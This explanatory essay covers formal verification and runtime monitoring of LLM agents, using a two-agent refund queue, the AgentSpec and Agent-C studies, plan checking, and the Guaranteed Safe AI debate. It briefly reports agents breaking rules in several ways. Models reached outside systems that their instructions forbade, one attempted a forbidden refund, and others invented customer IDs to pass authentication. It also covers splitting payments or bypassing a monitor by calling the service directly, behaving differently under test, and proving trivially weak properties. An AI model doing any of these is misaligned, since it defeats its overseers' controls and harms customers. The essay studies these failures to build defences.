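The loss of the domain model matters most. When a rule kept the EO-1 satellite's transceiver from switching on, engineers found the rule and removed it, but a neural network has no such rule to remove. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact can simplify the analysis, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks this makes its conclusions irrelevant. A language model also has no separate engine and domain model. Several missions could share a proof about a planner's engine, whereas a new version of a language model replaces everything at once.

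The lessons about Remote Agent's executive apply almost unchanged to an AI agent's runtime. Like the executive, the runtime has to keep several tasks going, wait for slow tools and recover when one fails. Its programmers can make the same mistake that stopped the executive on Deep Space 1. That mistake was in code written after the 1997 study, so a project needs to repeat the analysis whenever the runtime changes. The runtime's counterpart to the single command that could remove Remote Agent from control is a stop switch that works whatever the model does.

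Specialists could review every kind of command that Remote Agent sent, and they could do the same for an agent with ten tools such as "look up order" and "issue refund". They can't review every kind of action available to an agent with a tool that runs any program the model writes, because that tool alone allows an unlimited number of actions.

Wrong beliefs about the environment are also a problem for AI agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic's models got into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left open the internet access that their instructions ruled out.

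### Two agents and one task queue

Suppose that two agents issue refunds for a shop. They take tasks from a shared queue, and each task names a customer to repay. The shop wants every refund paid exactly once. In temporal logic, each task must satisfy

G (task added → F refund paid)

G (number of refunds paid for the task ≤ 1)

In the simplest design, each of two agents checks whether the next task is free, marks it as taken if it is, and then pays. A model checker finds that both agents can see the task as free before either marks it, so both pay. With one task, this happens in 12 of the 16 possible orders of steps. Putting the check and the marking in one critical section removes the error.

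The next trace shows a lost task. Agent A takes the task and its process crashes. The task stays marked as taken, like the lock that could outlive its owner in Deep Space 1's executive, and the customer never gets the money. The obvious repair is to have the runtime return a task to the queue if nobody finishes it within ten minutes. But that creates a new way to pay twice:

1. A takes the task and works slowly.
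2. After ten minutes, the runtime puts the task back in the queue.
3. B takes the task and pays.
4. A finishes and pays too.

The shop can prevent this by having the payment service reject a second payment with the same task number. Both properties then hold, as long as the agents don't keep failing on the same task forever.

This result doesn't require understanding the network, because each agent in the verification model may do anything the runtime permits at each step, including stalling, crashing and asking to pay at the wrong moment. Glück and Holzmann treated telephone callers the same way. The result therefore holds for any language model that acts only through this runtime, including future ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a system built on this idea, which treats the language model as a component whose next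 output is unpredictable.

The weak point is the payment service. If the shop's test version refuses duplicate payments and the real one doesn't, customers can be paid twice even though the proof is correct. EO-1's engineers had the same problem with the transceiver, which behaved differently on their testbed than on the spacecraft.

### A limit on payments

The shop also wants no refund above $500:

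G (refund paid → amount ≤ 500)

A runtime monitor can enforce this with one comparison before each payment, without searching states or predicting what the agent will do.

However, an agent can split a $900 payment into two payments of $450, each of which obeys the rule. If the shop meant to limit the daily total, the monitor has to keep a running sum. With two agents, that sum is shared data, so a race condition is possible. Suppose the agents have paid $400 of a $500 daily limit and each asks to pay $80. If the monitor checks both requests before recording either, it allows both and the total reaches $560. The monitor is small enough to model-check, and developers should do so to find errors like this one.

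The monitor must also detect every payment. An agent that can run its own programs might contact the payment service directly, without making the tool call that the monitor watches for, so the runtime has to block every other route to the service.

### What the user wanted

The shop's most important requirement is that the agents do what customers want. One could write

G (task finished → customer's intent served)

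but no variable in the system records whether the intent was served. Suppose a customer writes, "I'd like my money back unless you can get a new one here by Friday." An agent pays the right amount once, below the limit, although a replacement was in stock. It has satisfied every formal property and done the wrong thing.

Engineers can add substitute checks, such as requiring that the customer confirmed the refund before the agent paid it. Each check catches some mistakes, but there is no clear point at which the list is complete. Spacecraft teams had an easier time because operators expressed their wishes in terms the planner already used, such as an hour of navigation work a day. People translated the wishes into those terms, and other people could review the translation before launch. A language-model agent does much of that translation itself, and does it again for each request.

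### Rules that run alongside the agent

Most of the practical research concerns rules like the payment limit. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and an action to take. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the action is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. Checking the conditions takes one to three milliseconds.

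Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those cases, the rules caught 91%. Most of the misses were code that leaks secrets indirectly. People who inspected the flagged programs judged about one in six harmless. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

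They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples. Its rule against unsafe pouring banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant, and its rule enforcing a speed limit in fog or rain applied only in the fast lane. Rules that are too weak or too strong are also familiar errors in domain models. Newer language models would probably make fewer of these errors.

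Many important rules concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Agent-C records every tool call and result. When the language model proposes another call, Agent-C turns the rules and the record into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the new call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call. If the model's internals are accessible, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call.

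Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one task, a customer insists on a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, even though its instructions forbade this. Agent-C blocked the refund, and Claude passed the case to a person.

| Model | Obeyed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed tasks within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
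|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The 100% refers to the rules as engineers wrote them. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed rule checks only that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", so it would allow a refund to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool checks ownership separately. Another policy lets customers identify themselves by e-mail address or by name and zip code. The printed rule accepts only the e-mail address, which is too strict, though it may be a shortened example. At least a quarter of the tasks failed even though every call obeyed the rules.

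*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on the same benchmark. The agents used two small language models, and a second copy of the same model checked each action against the policy. The checker intervened in up to 94% of episodes, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Many invented a customer's identity number to get past the authentication step. With checking, the models also processed two to three times as much text.

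This is weak evidence against formal monitors, because the checker was a language model following written instructions. The system also let the last proposal through after a few rejections, so an intervention did not always prevent the action. Agent-C's rule would have stopped the invented identities, since it requires a successful customer lookup whose result matches the owner of the order. Still, a monitor that refuses a bad action leaves the agent to find a good one, which can be difficult. Sah and colleagues' agent recovered from a refusal in at most 21% of cases.

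A monitor may also act too late. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns from earlier runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. It gave self-driving software up to 39 seconds' warning and reduced unsafe behavior in household agents by 65%. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach to enforcement, but note that its guarantees cover single actions or short sequences. They also rate most of the field's main findings at the lowest level of certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies.

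### Checking plans before agents carry them out

Checking a finished plan was one of the easier jobs on Deep Space 1, because the plan already had a precise form. A language model often writes its plan in ordinary prose, which has to be translated before a model checker can check it. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn each plan into states and transitions, and its goal into a formula of the form F (goal). A model checker then determined whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the language model that translated a plan also judged it directly.

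| Model | Correct verdicts through the model checker | Correct verdicts when judging directly | Translations without a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 80.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 99.6% | 6.9% |

The first column of percentages leaves out the unusable translations. Counting them as wrong would reduce GPT-5's score to about 89%. The formal check therefore made the verdicts less accurate on this test and took three times as long. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed the model checker even though they didn't fully reflect the plan.

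In this design, one language model reads the plan and writes both the verification model and the property. If it misreads the task, both may contain the same mistake, just as EO-1's generated checks repeated errors from the planner's domain model. Better translation would reduce this risk but not remove it.

*VeriPlan* (2025) describes a tool that lets users set the rules for an everyday plan and decide how strictly each applies. A model checker then compares the language model's plan with those rules. Dantas and colleagues report that a study with 12 users found better plans and greater satisfaction. The rules come from the person the plan is for, but that person can still forget to include one.

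A third approach checks the fixed part of an agent system, the workflow that many developers write in advance to set the order in which agents and tools run. The tool AgentProof analyzed 18 such workflows and found that 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule requiring human approval. It can check 5,000 steps in under a second. But it can't check a plan that an agent makes while running, and Dantas and colleagues point out that most real agents work that way.

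### The AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, a language model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover. A comparison with pictures the model had not been given led engineers to change the route.

NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters on 10 December. The planning took place on Earth. Human planners normally choose waypoints, and the rover steers itself around obstacles between them. For these drives, Anthropic's Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and chose the waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

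Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, which tracked over 500,000 variables to predict its position and any hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves. Ground-level pictures showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital pictures had, so the drivers divided that part of the route into smaller segments.

Neither account mentions formal verification. The simulation tested one plan in great detail, but its number of variables doesn't show how accurately it represented the sand. A proof that the route avoided every hazard on the orbital map wouldn't have shown how accurate the map was, either. Checking the plan before execution suits a language model well because the plan is short, people have time to inspect it, and a familiar executive carries it out. An agent that chooses its next action every few seconds leaves no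 time for such a review.

### The dispute over proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want to extend proofs from the software around an AI system to the system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of this approach. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that anyone can check, showing that the system meets the specification or at least bounding the probability that it doesn't.

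Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and an AI system might recognize a test and behave differently during it. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed better theory. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to meet a similar standard before using those systems.

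Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. One proposal would require proof that each DNA sequence a machine makes is harmless to people. Hatfield-Dodds replies that nobody understands human biology nearly well enough to write the model such a proof would need.

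The size of the network is less of an obstacle to this program than it first appears, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check the system's output instead of its internals, as the queue example did. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes another way around it, in which an automated method examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a readable program that did the same thing. A formal tool then proved that program correct for all numbers. But that proof required an exact definition of addition, and there is no such definition of "good advice".

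Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, an *ε* of 0.01% gives about 90%, and 0.1% gives 37%. The formula is sound, but someone has to supply *ε*. DART's engineers simulated a receiver that measured velocity perfectly, so a model built from that simulator would have had a zero probability of velocity error.

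They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work, which implies that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system needs to understand only the part of the world involved in one harmful plan to carry it out, but a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

The strongest defense of verifying AI agents against a world model is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. Two spacecraft cases support this. EO-1's tests shared a false assumption with the testbed, so relying on testing instead of formal methods would not have prevented the mistake. DART's requirements already contained a realistic range for the velocity error, and an engineer who had to write a world model might have looked it up. For ispace's lander, though,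 the model would have had to include a cliff that the simulations had not adequately covered.

The hardest disagreement is about how to model people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviors for each person and proving the system safe for all of them. This works for a telephone caller, who can do only a few things to the exchange, but it is much harder for someone reading a persuasive message. A set that is too small leaves out real reactions, while a set of every conceivable reaction always includes a harmful one, so no message can be proven safe.

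A critic responding to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the program, raised a similar question, asking how anyone could build a complete model of human psychology. The critic also asked how much valuable work such systems could do if they were limited to tasks whose results can be formally verified. Proofs look most promising for tasks like managing the shop's queue, where people built the environment and can describe it, and least promising for systems that advise or persuade.

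### When proofs become cheap

AI has removed much of the labor from proof itself. In one approach that Dantas and colleagues describe, a language model writes a program together with precise statements of what it must do, and a tool called Dafny checks the program against them. One such system, DafnyPro, produced correct proofs for 86% of the problems in the DafnyBench benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. By contrast, after the Spirit failure, JPL's engineers got only a partial proof about the design of one file-system function from three months of work with a theorem prover.

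This changes the economics of verifying engines and runtimes. With the invented costs used earlier, verification paid for itself only after more than six missions. If AI cut those costs by 90%, it would pay for itself on the first mission. Of Chien's four obstacles, the shortage of experts should shrink most. Tractability should improve too, because a proof can cover systems too large to search exhaustively.

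Easier proofs don't make it easy to choose what to prove. The people running a shop or a space mission still have to work out what their software must guarantee, and the answer changes as the software does. If DART's engineers had assumed a perfect receiver, easier proofs would only have helped them prove the wrong claim sooner.

Making proofs less work can still help people find bad assumptions, because engineers can repeat a proof under different ones. They could let a sensor return any value while its device is off, let a turn last any length of time, or let the payment service accept duplicates. If the proof then fails, safety depends on the assumption they relaxed, and someone can check that assumption against the real hardware or service. A person still has to decide which possibilities to try and which failures are realistic, because almost no system can be proved safe if every part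 may do anything.

When one AI system writes the program, the property and the proof, there is a new risk that it will choose a property that is easy to prove but means little. For example, a program that never pays anyone satisfies both "no refund above $500" and "no refund paid twice". Engineers can test for this by planting errors. If they make the payment service accept duplicates and the proof still succeeds, the property may be too weak, or the program may never pay at all. This test covers only the kinds of error that someone thinks to plant.
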